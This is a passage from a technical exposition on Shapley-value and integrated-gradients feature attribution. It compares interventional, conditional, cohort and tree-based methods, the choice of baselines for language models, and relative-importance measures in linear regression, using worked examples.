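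No data could distinguish f_2 from a model that predicts 0 for every input, yet the second model's interventional scores are all 0. A third model, 1,000 × f_2, also matches them on every possible input, and its scores are about −24, −24 and 48. Changing a model's output at a single impossible input can therefore make its scores arbitrarily large. Changes of this kind can also hide unfair behaviour from an audit.

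Ordinary models can have this ambiguity too. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2021) point out in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* that whenever features obey a constraint, many different formulas give the same predictions on all real data. Suppose a bank records each applicant's card debt, mortgage and total debt. A model that uses the total makes the same predictions as one that adds up the two parts. Interventional scores credit the total in the first model and the parts in the second, while conditional scores are the same for both.

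Frye and colleagues also show how hybrids can distort the explanation of an accurate model. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 readings each. In 99% of the cases, a hidden switch set all 20 readings near 0 or all near 1. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five readings were set opposite to the other fifteen. An outlier detector classified every case correctly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if the first five readings received the five largest Shapley values. A quarter of the interventional explanations failed this test when the readings had hardly any noise, and two-thirds failed when they had the most. Conditional explanations failed far less often.

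The failures arise because half of the random cases used to fill in missing features have the opposite setting. Combining their readings with those of the explained case produces a mixture of zeros and ones, which is an outlier even if none of the first five readings comes from the explained case. The detector flags the mixture, and features that behaved normally get some of the credit. Frye and colleagues call such errors unambiguous, but the test assumes that a feature is important if it broke the usual pattern. That definition is reasonable for someone asking why this case looked unusual.

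### Staying on the manifold

The conditional value function solves the problem in principle, because it averages f over cases that could occur. In practice, the data may contain no other case with exactly the applicant's age, income and debts. The methods below differ in how they deal with this lack of matching cases.

One way is to count cases that nearly match. As Mase and colleagues describe it, the method Aas and colleagues proposed in 2019 measures how far each observed case lies from the explained one, scaling the distances by the data's covariances. It then takes a weighted average in which closer cases count for more. To explain a patient with a systolic pressure of 95, it would draw the missing diastolic pressure mostly from patients whose systolic pressure is close to 95. A mismatched pair such as 95 and 110 then has little influence, but its weight is still positive. The analyst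 also has to choose, for each set of features, how quickly the weights fall with distance. Frye and colleagues add that such methods don't scale to complex data.

Frye and colleagues offer two alternatives that learn the dependence from data. The first is a generative method that trains a variational autoencoder, in which one neural network compresses each case into a few numbers and another reconstructs the case from them. A third network learns to predict likely values of those numbers from the features in u alone. To estimate v(u), the analyst samples values from this third network, decodes each sample into a complete artificial case, runs f on those cases and averages the results.

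The second alternative is supervised and skips the artificial cases. It trains a new model g, which sees only the features in u, to predict the output of f for the full case. Training minimizes the average of

( f(x) − g(x_u) )²

over real cases x and random sets u, drawn with the same weights as in the Shapley formula. The prediction that minimizes expected squared error is the conditional mean, so with enough data and flexibility g(x_u) approaches the conditional v(u). During this process f runs only on real inputs.

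The same squared error measures how good any estimate of v(u) is. It cannot reach zero, because the features in u do not fully determine f(x). Frye and colleagues report these errors:

| Data | Interventional | Generative | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

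The drug data have only ten yes-or-no features, few enough to compute the conditional averages directly. Doing so gives an error of 0.0436, which the supervised method almost matches. That method also needed about a tenth as many evaluations of f as the generative one. But an analyst must train a new g for every model, whereas one generative model can serve many models that share the same data.

Either way, explaining one black box depends on another. If the generative model produces implausible patients, f is extrapolating again, and if g is inaccurate, its errors pass into the scores. The table can show which estimate is better on average, but not whether a particular applicant's explanation is sound. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) consider g even harder to train than f, since g has to handle every possible set of missing features.

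Their own method, ManifoldShap, starts from the interventional value function and discards inputs that fall outside a chosen region M of the input space:

v(u) = E( f(x_u, Z_−u) | (x_u, Z_−u) is in M )

The analyst first trains a classifier to recognize inputs that belong to M. For each set u, the analyst then forms the usual hybrids, drops those the classifier rejects, and averages f over the rest. In the f_2 example, a correct classifier rejects (1, 1, 0), so every v(u) and all three scores are zero. If it mistakenly accepts that one input, the scores return to −1/42, −1/42 and 1/21.

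This differs from conditioning because the remaining hybrids keep their original weights, apart from a rescaling to account for those dropped. Suppose a few 22-year-olds have high incomes, so the combination is rare but lies inside M. The conditional average gives it little weight, whereas ManifoldShap weights it in proportion to how common high incomes are among applicants of all ages.

The scores then depend on where M ends. Taufiq and colleagues suggest defining M as either all points where the data's density exceeds a threshold or the smallest region that holds a set share of the data, such as 99.9%. A larger region brings the scores closer to interventional ones but also makes them depend more on the model's behavior far from the data. A smaller region reduces that dependence but discards more hybrids, a serious loss when the data occupy only a thin slice of the input space. Mase and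 colleagues doubt that anyone can locate the boundary reliably.

Taufiq and colleagues tested the compromise with two features whose correlation was 0.85. They used the true outcome function, f(x) = x_1, and an altered version that adds 5x_2 outside a region estimated to hold 99.9% of the data. Both functions had zero test error. The table gives the share of 500 cases in which x_2 received a larger score than x_1.

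| Value function | True function | Altered function |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0% | More than 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | About 10% |

ManifoldShap was much more stable, though not completely so. For the true function, the conditional value function ranked x_2 first in more than 30% of cases. Taufiq and colleagues treat that as an error because the function ignores x_2, but whether a variable can get credit through correlation alone depends on how importance is defined.

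Cohort Shapley avoids both artificial inputs and a second model. The analyst decides, for each feature, when another case counts as similar to the explained one. For a yes-or-no feature, similar can simply mean equal. For age or income, it might mean within a fixed distance, within a certain percentage, or in the same range. The cohort C(u) contains every observed case that is similar on all the features in u, and the value function is its average prediction:

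v(u) = (1/|C(u)|) × Σ f(x_i), summed over the cases i in C(u)

With no features in u, the cohort is the whole data set. Each added feature narrows it, and a feature is important if narrowing on it changes the average prediction a lot. Suppose a bank's model gives all applicants an average default risk of 10%, applicants in their early twenties 16%, and those among them with low incomes 18%. If age comes first, it gets 6 percentage points and income gets 2. Starting with income would give different increments, and the Shapley value averages over the orders as before. The cohort is never empty, because it always includes the case being explained.

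The calculation uses only a table of cases and their predictions, so it works even when the model is secret. However, it depends on a rule for which cases count as similar. Narrow age ranges leave few cases to average, and wide ones group quite different people together. Mase and colleagues cite statistical studies that found little benefit from more than five groups in one setting and about ten in another. They argue that a visible rule, even an arbitrary one, is more transparent than a neural network that estimates conditional distributions. That argument is persuasive where people may contest a decision, because an applicant can see which cases were used for comparison and object to the choice.

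When there are many features, however, cohorts soon run out of other cases. With 1,000 cases and independent features, each divided into five equally common ranges, narrowing on one feature leaves about 200 cases, on two about 40, on three about 8, and on four fewer than 2 besides the explained case. Once the explained case is alone, further features cannot change the average, so the early features in each order get nearly all the credit. Coarser ranges delay this, but the cohort narrowed on every feature may then still contain several cases. The scores then add up to that cohort's average prediction minus the overall average, instead of f(x) minus the overall average.

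Researchers disagree about how to classify TreeSHAP, a fast and popular algorithm for tree-based models. It can average over the training cases in all the leaves of a tree that are compatible with the features in u, so Mase and colleagues list it with cohort Shapley as a method that uses only observed data. They object, however, that the tree's splits, which depend on the outcomes it was fitted to, determine which cases count as similar. Frye and colleagues found that TreeSHAP's scores on the drug data roughly followed the interventional ones, and concluded that it does not provide on-manifold explanations. Using real cases is therefore not enough to make a score conditional, because the score also depends on how those cases are weighted.

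### The case for evaluating the model anywhere

Defenders of interventional scores reply that f is a function, and its behavior at any input is a fact about it. Taufiq and colleagues report a related argument from Janzing and colleagues, that a feature's score should capture the effect of setting that feature. Conditioning on an applicant's age of 22 also shifts the likely incomes and debts, so the change in the average prediction mixes the effect of age with theirs. To isolate the effect of age, we have to vary it independently of the other features, which breaks the correlations that keep inputs realistic.

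An engineer who is debugging a model may want to know how it behaves on impossible inputs. No patient has a diastolic pressure above the systolic one, but a nurse can type the two numbers into the wrong boxes. The database then contains a record that describes no possible patient, and the model will process it. Whether an input "could occur" therefore depends on whether the question is about patients or database records.

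Distribution shift, a change in the data between training and use, strengthens the case for shuffling. Hooker and Mentch's two-feature forest relied on x_2 only in corners with almost no data. If the correlation between the features later weakens, new points will fall in those corners and the forest will mispredict them. Shuffling x_2 reveals this weakness in advance, while conditional draws would mostly miss it because they stay close to the diagonal.

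Frye and colleagues object that evaluating a model on spliced data is not a controlled study of its behaviour, especially for neural networks, which can be wildly wrong on unfamiliar inputs. The objection is strongest against the averaging, because an interventional score weights spliced inputs by how often random mixing produces them, and there is little reason to expect next year's data to follow the same proportions. An engineer can't tell from the score of 1/21 for x_3 in f_2 that one impossible input caused it, and would learn more from running f on (1, 1, 0). Testing f on every input is justified because it has a definite value everywhere, but its values on impossible inputs don't necessarily belong in an explanation of why a real applicant was refused.

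### Removed words and internal units

The same choice arises with language models, because there is no neutral way to remove a word from a sentence. Deleting it shifts the position of every later word and may leave the sentence ungrammatical. Replacing it with a placeholder inserts a string that may be rare in the training data. Hiding it from the model's attention mechanism, which controls which words influence one another, also creates a situation the model may not have learned to handle.

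Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, study missingness bias, the distortion that such replacements cause. In one of their examples, a model correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan, but its prediction changes to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant parts of the scan, although the tumour is still visible. An importance method would wrongly count those parts as evidence of a tumour.

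They gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct medical exam questions with between none and 90% of the words replaced by a placeholder. They measured bias by comparing how often the model chose each answer with and without the replacements, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the frequencies match. They ran the same comparison on images and tables. Using other replacement values gave inconsistent results across the three kinds of data. Built-in support for missing features sometimes made the bias worse, as with a tree-based model on two medical tables.

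The measure also has a weakness, because it counts a sensible response to missing input as bias. A doctor who knows nothing about a patient should guess the most common diagnosis. A model that does the same when most of its input is missing will predict the most common answer more often than before.

The correction that Sridhar and colleagues propose takes little computation because it leaves the model unchanged and applies a linear adjustment to its output scores, z → Wz + b, where z is the list of scores for the possible answers. They fit W and b so that the adjusted output for an input with missing parts predicts the model's answer to the complete input, preferably with a separate adjustment for each proportion of missing parts. This often reduced the bias more than retraining the model did. Like Frye and colleagues' supervised method, the correction learns to predict the full-input answer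 from partial input. It is much simpler, but it cannot restore any distinction that the original output scores have lost. It also requires access to those scores, which some commercial language models do not provide, and the resulting explanation describes the adjusted model.

Researchers who switch off a unit in a language model to see what it contributes must choose a replacement value. They can set the unit's activation to zero, to its average over many texts, or to the value it takes on some other text. Suppose a unit is always near 10 on English text and near 20 on French text, with equal amounts of each. The unit never takes the value zero or its average, 15. Copying the value from a randomly chosen text gives a realistic 10 or 20, but when the model is reading English, half the time the copied value comes from French while the other units are still processing English. The model is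 then working from a combination of activations it would not normally produce, so its output is as much an extrapolation as a prediction for a patient with a blood pressure of 95 over 110. Copying only from other English texts avoids the mismatch, but then the experiment cannot show what the unit contributes to telling the two languages apart.

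## Scores that need a differentiable model

The value functions so far need only the model's predictions, but another family of scores uses its derivatives. The partial derivative ∂f/∂x_j is the rate at which the prediction changes when x_j changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. In a linear model it equals the coefficient β_j. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) treats the derivative as a neural network's natural counterpart to a linear model's coefficient, so the derivative times x_j is a simple local score. The score also takes little compute, because backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, gives the derivatives for all features in one pass.

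However, a slope describes only the immediate surroundings of the input. Sundararajan and colleagues show the problem with a function of one feature:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

Suppose a model's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, although moving it from 0 to 2 changed the output by 1. This is called saturation. The zero gradient correctly shows that a small change in x at 2 would not affect the output, but that is a different question from how much the move from 0 to 2 mattered.

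Classifiers often saturate because they convert an unbounded score, the logit, into a probability p between 0 and 1. The slope of p with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p = 0.5 but about 0.001 when p = 0.999. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) avoids this by explaining the logit instead of the probability. That removes the factor p(1 − p), which is common to all the features' gradients, but units inside the network can still saturate.

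Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, ranked the features in a model of Bangalore house prices by their plain gradients. They then switched the features in that order from one house's values to another's, and the predictions changed no faster than they did with a random order. The test is somewhat unfair to gradients because they don't take the second house into account.

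### Adding up slopes along a path

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the slope over the whole way from a baseline b to the input x:

IG_j = (x_j − b_j) × ∫_0^1 ∂f/∂x_j( b + α(x − b) ) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from b to x. The integral is the average slope in x_j along that line, and the factor in front is the distance that x_j travels. In the saturated example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the way to x = 2 and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1/2 × 2 = 1.

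The scores always sum to the change in output if f is smooth. To see why, let g(α) = f(b + α(x − b)) be the prediction along the line. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σ_j (x_j − b_j) × ∂f/∂x_j( b + α(x − b) )

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(b), and integrating the right side gives the sum of the scores. This equality is the efficiency property again, usually called completeness.

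In practice, the analyst replaces the integral with an average over equally spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the true difference, and they advise checking this each time. The main argument for gradients is that they take little computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so following even one of the orders in a Shapley calculation takes 10,000 runs of the model.

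The scores can also expose mistakes. In a chemistry network, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that atoms with different neighbours received identical scores. This happened because a design flaw kept the network from fully combining atom and bond information.

### The same endpoints, different scores

Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley both divide f(x) − f(b) among the features, so it is tempting to see the first as a fast approximation to the second. But they are different definitions. Take f(x) = x_1x_2², with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). On the line between them both features equal α, so

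IG_1 = ∫_0^1 α² dα = 1/3

IG_2 = ∫_0^1 2α × α dα = 2/3

Baseline Shapley uses only the model's outputs at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Each feature adds 1 if it comes second and nothing if it comes first, so each gets the average, 1/2.

Suppose x_1 is the price of land per square metre, x_2 is the side of a square plot, and f is the price of the plot, with units chosen so that all three equal 1 for this plot. If the analyst records the plot's area instead of its side, the price is x_1 times the area, and integrated gradients give 1/2 each. Baseline Shapley gives 1/2 each either way. Integrated gradients change because a straight path in price and side is not straight in price and area. When the side is half its final length, the area is only a quarter of its final size. Lerma and Lucas (2021) show the effect of the path geometrically in *Symmetry-Preserving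 Paths in Integrated Gradients*. For f(x) = x_1x_2, the score of x_1 is the area under the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the score of x_2 is the area above it.

Sundararajan and Najmi relate the two definitions by cutting each feature's move into many small steps and treating every step as a separate player. If f is smooth, the sum of the Shapley values of a feature's steps approaches its integrated gradient as the steps shrink. The ordinary Shapley value moves one feature at a time, each in a single step, along the edges of a cube, while integrated gradients move all the features together along its diagonal.

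For f(x) = min(x_1, x_2), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to x_1, the smaller feature, and baseline Shapley gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it "somewhat subjective" which answer is better. Integrated gradients are less stable, though, because all the credit moves from x_1 to x_2 when the input changes from (1, 1.01) to (1.01, 1). Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, identify a common class of functions for which integrated gradients can be this sensitive to the input.

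The two methods agree if f is additive, and also if it is multilinear, meaning that no term contains a feature to a higher power than one, as in x_1x_2 + x_1x_3. Hama and colleagues extend the agreement to a wider class. Let z_j be the share of its move from baseline to input that feature j has completed, so that the baseline is (0, ..., 0) and the input is (1, ..., 1). Their Theorem 1 covers any product of the form

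f(z) = h(z_1) × h(z_2) × ... × h(z_k)

with the same differentiable h for every feature. Both methods then give each of the k features (h(1)^k − h(0)^k)/k. Their Corollary 1 extends this to sums of such products, each with its own h and its own set of features, such as exp(z_1)exp(z_2) + cos(z_1)cos(z_2). The function x_1x_2² is not covered because its two features enter through different functions, z and z².

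Hama and colleagues call these interactions "still quite special", since swapping the features in a product must leave it unchanged. A trained network need not meet that condition. Whether integrated gradients and baseline Shapley agree can also depend on the input and baseline. For (x_1 + x_2)³ with a baseline of (0, 0), both methods give each feature 4 at the input (1, 1). At (5, 1), Sundararajan and Najmi report 180 and 36 from integrated gradients, and 170 and 46 from baseline Shapley.

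### Baselines, noise and the inputs in between

A feature with the same value in b and x always gets a score of zero, because x_j − b_j = 0. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that with a black image as the baseline, the black pixels of a blackbird get no credit when the model recognizes the bird. Baseline Shapley also gives such features a score of zero. Researchers have tried averaging the scores from a black and a white baseline, or from many training images used as baselines, but averaging also changes the definition.

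The scores also tend to be noisy, because the gradient of a deep network can change sharply between nearly identical inputs. One remedy is to average the scores over several copies of the input, each with random noise added. Another is to adjust the path along which gradients are accumulated so that less noise is picked up.

The inputs along the path may be more realistic than hybrids. The midpoint between patients with blood pressures of 95 over 60 and 170 over 110 is 132.5 over 85, which is quite possible, unlike the hybrid of 95 over 110. Sundararajan and Najmi make a similar point about images. A path from a black image passes through dimmer versions of the picture, while baseline Shapley mixes black pixels with pixels from the picture.

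But a straight line can leave the data manifold too. The earlier model f_2(x) = x_1x_2(1 − x_3) predicts 0 for every possible case, yet integrated gradients give the same nonzero scores as baseline Shapley did, because f_2 is multilinear.

### Jumps, kinks and categories

Suppose a bank approves every applicant who earns more than 40,000 dollars. The slope of this rule is 0 at every income except 40,000, where it is undefined. Integrated gradients therefore give income a score of 0, even when the path runs from a refusal to an approval. Decision trees, random forests and boosted trees have the same problem, because their predictions change only in jumps.

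Kinks are less serious. Many neural networks use ReLU units, which compute max(0, z) and have a kink at z = 0. Sundararajan and colleagues required f to be continuous and to have derivatives almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas show that this isn't enough. Cantor's staircase is a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so its integrated gradient would be 0. They prove that the scores sum to f(x) − f(b) under two conditions:

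- f is Lipschitz continuous, which means that its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the distance the input moves.
- f is differentiable at almost every point of the path itself.

A step in the model's output violates the first condition. ReLU networks satisfy it, and their kinks normally don't affect the integral because a straight path crosses them only at isolated points.

The exception is a path that runs along a kink, such as the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) for max(x_1, x_2). A network can compute this function as x_1 + max(0, x_2 − x_1) or as x_2 + max(0, x_1 − x_2). Software usually takes the slope of max(0, z) at z = 0 to be 0, so the first version gives all the credit to x_1 and the second gives it all to x_2.

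An analyst can also use small finite steps instead of derivatives. To score feature j, Hama and colleagues divide the diagonal into R steps, move only feature j forward by 1/R at each one, and add up the changes in output. This handles kinks, as well as jumps that depend on only one feature. But if approval requires both z_1 > 1/2 and z_2 > 1/2, moving either feature alone from the diagonal never changes the decision, so both scores are 0.

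*Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) extends integrated gradients to lending models that combine trees with neural networks. The method integrates the gradient where the model is smooth and credits each jump separately. According to *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020), it credits a jump at one feature's threshold entirely to that feature and uses Shapley values where several thresholds meet.

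This restores the correct sum, but a small change in the baseline can shift all the credit from one feature to another. Suppose a bank approves applicants with an income above 40,000 and debts below 10,000. The applicant has an income of 60,000 and debts of 5,000, and the baseline income is 20,000, so income crosses its threshold halfway along the path. If the baseline debt is 16,000, debt crosses its threshold slightly later and gets all the credit for the approval. If it is 14,000, debt crosses first, and income gets all the credit. Baseline Shapley gives each feature 1/2 in both cases.

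Binary and categorical features raise a different problem because they have no values between categories, such as "married" and "unmarried" or blood types A and O. Most networks will accept 0.5 for a yes-or-no feature, but the data contain no examples showing what the output should be there. If x_1 and x_2 can only be 0 or 1, then x_1x_2² and x_1x_2 are equal on every possible input, yet integrated gradients gives x_1 1/3 of the credit and x_2 2/3 for the first formula, and splits the credit equally for the second.

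In their paper on deletion and insertion tests, Hama, Mase and Owen consider three ways to handle binary features. The analyst can treat the features as continuous, interpolate between the model's outputs at the valid values, or let each feature jump at some point on the path. With m binary features, interpolation takes on the order of 2^m evaluations, and if they all jump at the same point, there are m! possible orders. Hama, Mase and Owen recommend the first option because it is much simpler.

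### Shapley values for trees

For trees, TreeSHAP is a better solution than repairing the gradient. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, designed it to use the structure of a tree to compute exact Shapley values in polynomial rather than exponential time. The original version computes v(u) by following the case down the tree. At a split on a feature in u, it takes the branch the case belongs to. At any other split, it takes both branches and weights each by its share of the training cases.

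The table illustrates this definition with 100 applicants. It gives the number in each group and the default risk the model predicts.

| | Debt above 10,000 | Debt below 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Income below 40,000 | 40 applicants, 20% | 10 applicants, 20% |
| Income above 40,000 | 10 applicants, 12% | 40 applicants, 4% |

The average prediction is 12.8%, and the case to explain has a high income, low debt and a risk of 4%. A tree that makes these predictions can split on income first or on debt first. Suppose u contains only debt. If the tree splits on income first, half the weight goes to each income branch, and v(u) = (20 + 4)/2 = 12. If it splits on debt first, the algorithm follows the low-debt branch, where only 10 of the 50 applicants have low incomes, and v(u) = 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 4 = 7.2. The resulting scores, in percentage points, are as follows.

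| Value function | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP, income split first | −7.6 | −1.2 |
| TreeSHAP, debt split first | −4.0 | −4.8 |
| Conditional | −5.2 | −3.6 |
| Interventional | −6.4 | −2.4 |

All four rows sum to −8.8, but the more important feature differs between the two trees, even though they make the same predictions from the same data. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) explains that the original version of TreeSHAP approximates the conditional scores imperfectly and depends on how training happened to build the trees. A second version computes interventional scores, which depend only on the model's inputs and outputs. This version had become the software's default by 2023, so analysts need to report which one they used.

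Integrals are also useful for trees, because they can be applied to the value function, which can be smooth even when the model is not. In the original version, v(u) is a sum over the leaves, and each leaf contributes a product with one factor for each feature tested on the path to it. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) uses this product structure to write the Shapley value as an integral of polynomials. A four-point numerical integral is exact if no path tests more than eight different features.

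### Words and language models

Text consists of separate symbols, so a language model's output has no slope with respect to a word. But the model converts each token (a word or part of one) into a list of numbers called an embedding, and its output is differentiable with respect to those numbers. An analyst can compute an integrated gradient for each number in a token's embedding and add up the results to get one score for the token.

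Sundararajan and colleagues used all-zero embeddings as the baseline. They acknowledged that this is not a valid input, but argued that training gives unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is close to the embedding of an unimportant word. In a model that predicts what type of answer a question needs, the scores showed that "how many" pointed to a number and that the model had learned to treat the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

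Integrated gradients have had mixed results on newer models. *GrAInS* (2025) uses gradients to find influential tokens and then steers the model's behaviour with them. It compared several gradient methods and found integrated gradients the most reliable, both on language models and on models that also process images. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) concludes that integrated gradients perform poorly on large language models. In its example, they gave far too much credit to the earliest tokens and obscured the decisive word, "Columbia". Inputs near the all-zero baseline are unlike anything in training, and the gradients there are large, so that part of the path dominates the integral.

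These findings don't contradict each other directly. *GrAInS* needs only a good selection of top tokens, while *Jacobian Scopes* examines how credit spreads over the whole text. *Jacobian Scopes* also scores a token by the length of its vector of integrated gradients instead of the sum of the vector's entries, so the scores cannot be negative and no longer add up to the change in output.

A better baseline may solve part of the problem. Diffusion language models learn to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text, so they have a learned embedding that means "no information at this position". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses that embedding as its baseline and notes that ordinary next-token models have no trained equivalent. Only the two ends of the path are states the model was trained on, although the paper describes the whole path that way. A blend of 40% mask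 and 60% "Columbia", for example, corresponds to no token.

*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also uses masking. It masks the prompt, keeps the text generated so far, and integrates gradients at one of the model's internal layers. Repeating this during generation shows when each prompt word matters.

### Differentiating the weights instead of the model

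Cohort Shapley averages predictions over similar observed cases and needs no derivatives, but its exact cost grows exponentially with the number of features. Hama and colleagues reduce the cost with a version based on integrated gradients, which they call IGCS. Instead of including or excluding a case, they give it a weight that varies smoothly:

s_i(z) = Π (1 − z_j), over the features j on which case i differs from the explained case

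v(z) = Σ_i s_i(z) f(x_i) / Σ_i s_i(z)

Each z_j varies continuously from 0 to 1. At 0, feature j is ignored, and at 1, every case that differs on it has a weight of zero. When every z_j is either 0 or 1, v(z) is the ordinary cohort average. Feature j's score is the integral of the partial derivative of v with respect to z_j as all the z's increase together from 0 to 1. The predictions f(x_i) enter only as fixed numbers, so the model can have jumps and the features can be of any kind.

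Suppose two of the 100 applicants count as similar on a feature if they are on the same side of its threshold. With this definition, Cohort Shapley gives the conditional scores in the table, −5.2 for income and −3.6 for debt. IGCS gives about −5.1 and −3.7, although the gradient of the tree itself is zero.

Hama and colleagues argue that the two methods should also be close when there are many features. Most cases then differ from the explained one in many ways, so their weights are tiny for almost all settings of the dials, and v is nearly multilinear. This argument is suggestive but incomplete, because the path starts with every dial at 0, where all cases have full weight and the approximation fails, and much of the change in v occurs near there.

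IGCS needs only one number per case, so it can also explain the outcomes y or the model's errors, the residuals y − f(x). Ordinary integrated gradients cannot explain residuals, because y is known only for the observed cases, and two cases with identical features can have different outcomes.

Hama and colleagues used this to examine a network that uses 1,024 yes-or-no features to predict whether a molecule dissolves better in fat or in water. For the molecule with the largest error, they compared the scores for the correct value with the scores for the prediction. The biggest shortfall came from a feature present in only 26 of the 2,000 molecules. Its score was 0.032 for the correct value but 0.009 for the prediction, which suggests that the network had learned too little about a rare structure.

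## Credit for a variable the model never uses

Conditional scores can credit a feature that the model ignores. Suppose a model has two features, x_1 and x_2, and predicts f(x) = x_1. The second feature is an unused variable, because changing it never changes the prediction. The features are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is r. The table gives three value functions for a set of features u. The interventional and conditional ones are for a single case (x_1, x_2), and the global one is the share of the prediction's variance that the features in u explain.

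| Features in u | Interventional | Conditional | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | x_1 | x_1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | r x_2 | r² |
| 1, 2 | x_1 | x_1 | 1 |

The columns differ in substance only when x_2 is known alone. Someone who knows x_2 but not x_1 would expect x_1 to be r x_2, and so would expect that prediction too. With two features there are two orders, and each score is the average of two increments:

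Interventional: φ_1 = x_1, φ_2 = 0

Conditional: φ_1 = x_1 − r x_2/2, φ_2 = r x_2/2

Variance explained: φ_1 = 1 − r²/2, φ_2 = r²/2

*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) derives the last pair of scores, which are Shapley values of explained variance, known as Shapley effects. At a correlation of 0.9, the unused variable gets 0.405 of the variance, and its share approaches a half as the correlation approaches 1. Multiplying each case's local conditional score by its prediction and averaging over the population gives the global scores, 1 − r²/2 for the used variable and r²/2 for the unused one.

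The unused variable can rank first. With r = 0.8, x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 1.5, the conditional scores are 0.4 for x_1 and 0.6 for the unused x_2. This happens whenever x_1 lies between 0 and r x_2, which for Gaussian features is a share arcsin(r)/π of all cases. At a correlation of 0.85 the share is 32%, in line with a simulation by Taufiq and colleagues, where an unused variable ranked first by conditional score in more than 30% of cases.

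Crediting x_2 does not violate the dummy axiom. The axiom gives a feature zero if it adds nothing to the value function, but x_2 changes the conditional value function from 0 to r x_2 when it becomes known. Taufiq and colleagues list a different property, sensitivity, which requires a score of zero whenever the model f does not depend on the feature. The interventional value function satisfies both properties, but the conditional one satisfies only the dummy axiom. We therefore cannot use Shapley's axioms to show that crediting x_2 is a mistake.

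The correlation need not be strong or even visible in a scatter plot. Take the earlier model f_1(x) = x_1 − 2x_2, which ignores x_3, and suppose again that (1, 1, 0) cannot occur and the other seven combinations are equally common. The average prediction is −3/7. Among the three cases with x_3 = 0, the predictions are 0, −2 and 1, which average −1/3. Learning that x_3 = 0 therefore raises the expected prediction by 2/21, because it makes the low-scoring combination of x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 1 impossible. Once either of the other features is known to be 0, x_3 adds nothing. It comes first in two of the six orders, so

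φ_3 = (2/6) × (2/21) = 2/63 = 8/252

Mase and colleagues report this value for cohort Shapley, along with −139/252 for x_1 and 239/252 for x_2. The interventional scores are −3/7, 6/7 and 0.

### The exclusion requirement in linear regression

Statisticians had already argued about this in linear regression. In 1980 Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed adding the regressors to a model one at a time, recording how much each raises the explained variance, and averaging over all orders. This is the Shapley value with R² as the value function, although they did not derive it from game theory. The 2007 review by Grömping, in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, calls the method LMG after their initials and notes that several fields reinvented it. For two regressors with variance 1, correlation r and coefficients β_1 and β_2, it gives the first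 regressor

β_1² + β_1β_2r + (r²/2) × (β_2² − β_1²)

The last term moves credit from the regressor with the larger coefficient to the one with the smaller. If β_1 is zero, the first regressor still gets credit of r²β_2²/2.

Barry Feldman objected to LMG in 2005. He asked that the shares sum to the explained variance, that no share be negative, that a regressor with a nonzero coefficient get a nonzero share, and that a regressor with a zero coefficient get nothing. LMG fails only the last requirement, known as exclusion. Feldman's alternative averages the same increments but gives more weight to orders in which the early regressors leave little variance unexplained. With two regressors of equal variance, the order that starts with x_1 gets the weight β_1²/(β_1² + β_2²). If β_1 is zero, that order gets no weight, so only the order with x_1 last counts, and there x_1 adds nothing. In Grömping's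 example of three uncorrelated regressors with coefficients 4, 1 and 0.3, the order from largest to smallest coefficient gets 86% of the weight, compared with a sixth under LMG.

Grömping accepts exclusion for prediction, since a regressor with a zero coefficient adds nothing once the others are available. But Grömping rejects it when the analyst wants to know where to intervene, because the same regression can arise from different causal structures. Suppose rain affects a crop only by wetting the soil. In a regression of yield on rainfall and soil moisture, rainfall has a coefficient of zero, yet a drought would ruin the harvest. If rainfall is replaced with soil colour, which depends on moisture, the coefficient is again zero. Here a share of zero is right, because painting the soil would not help the crop. Grömping sees LMG's equalizing term as a precaution against uncertainty about the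 causal structure. The precaution is crude, because it gives soil colour as much credit as rainfall when the two are equally correlated with soil moisture.

### Dividing credit in proportion

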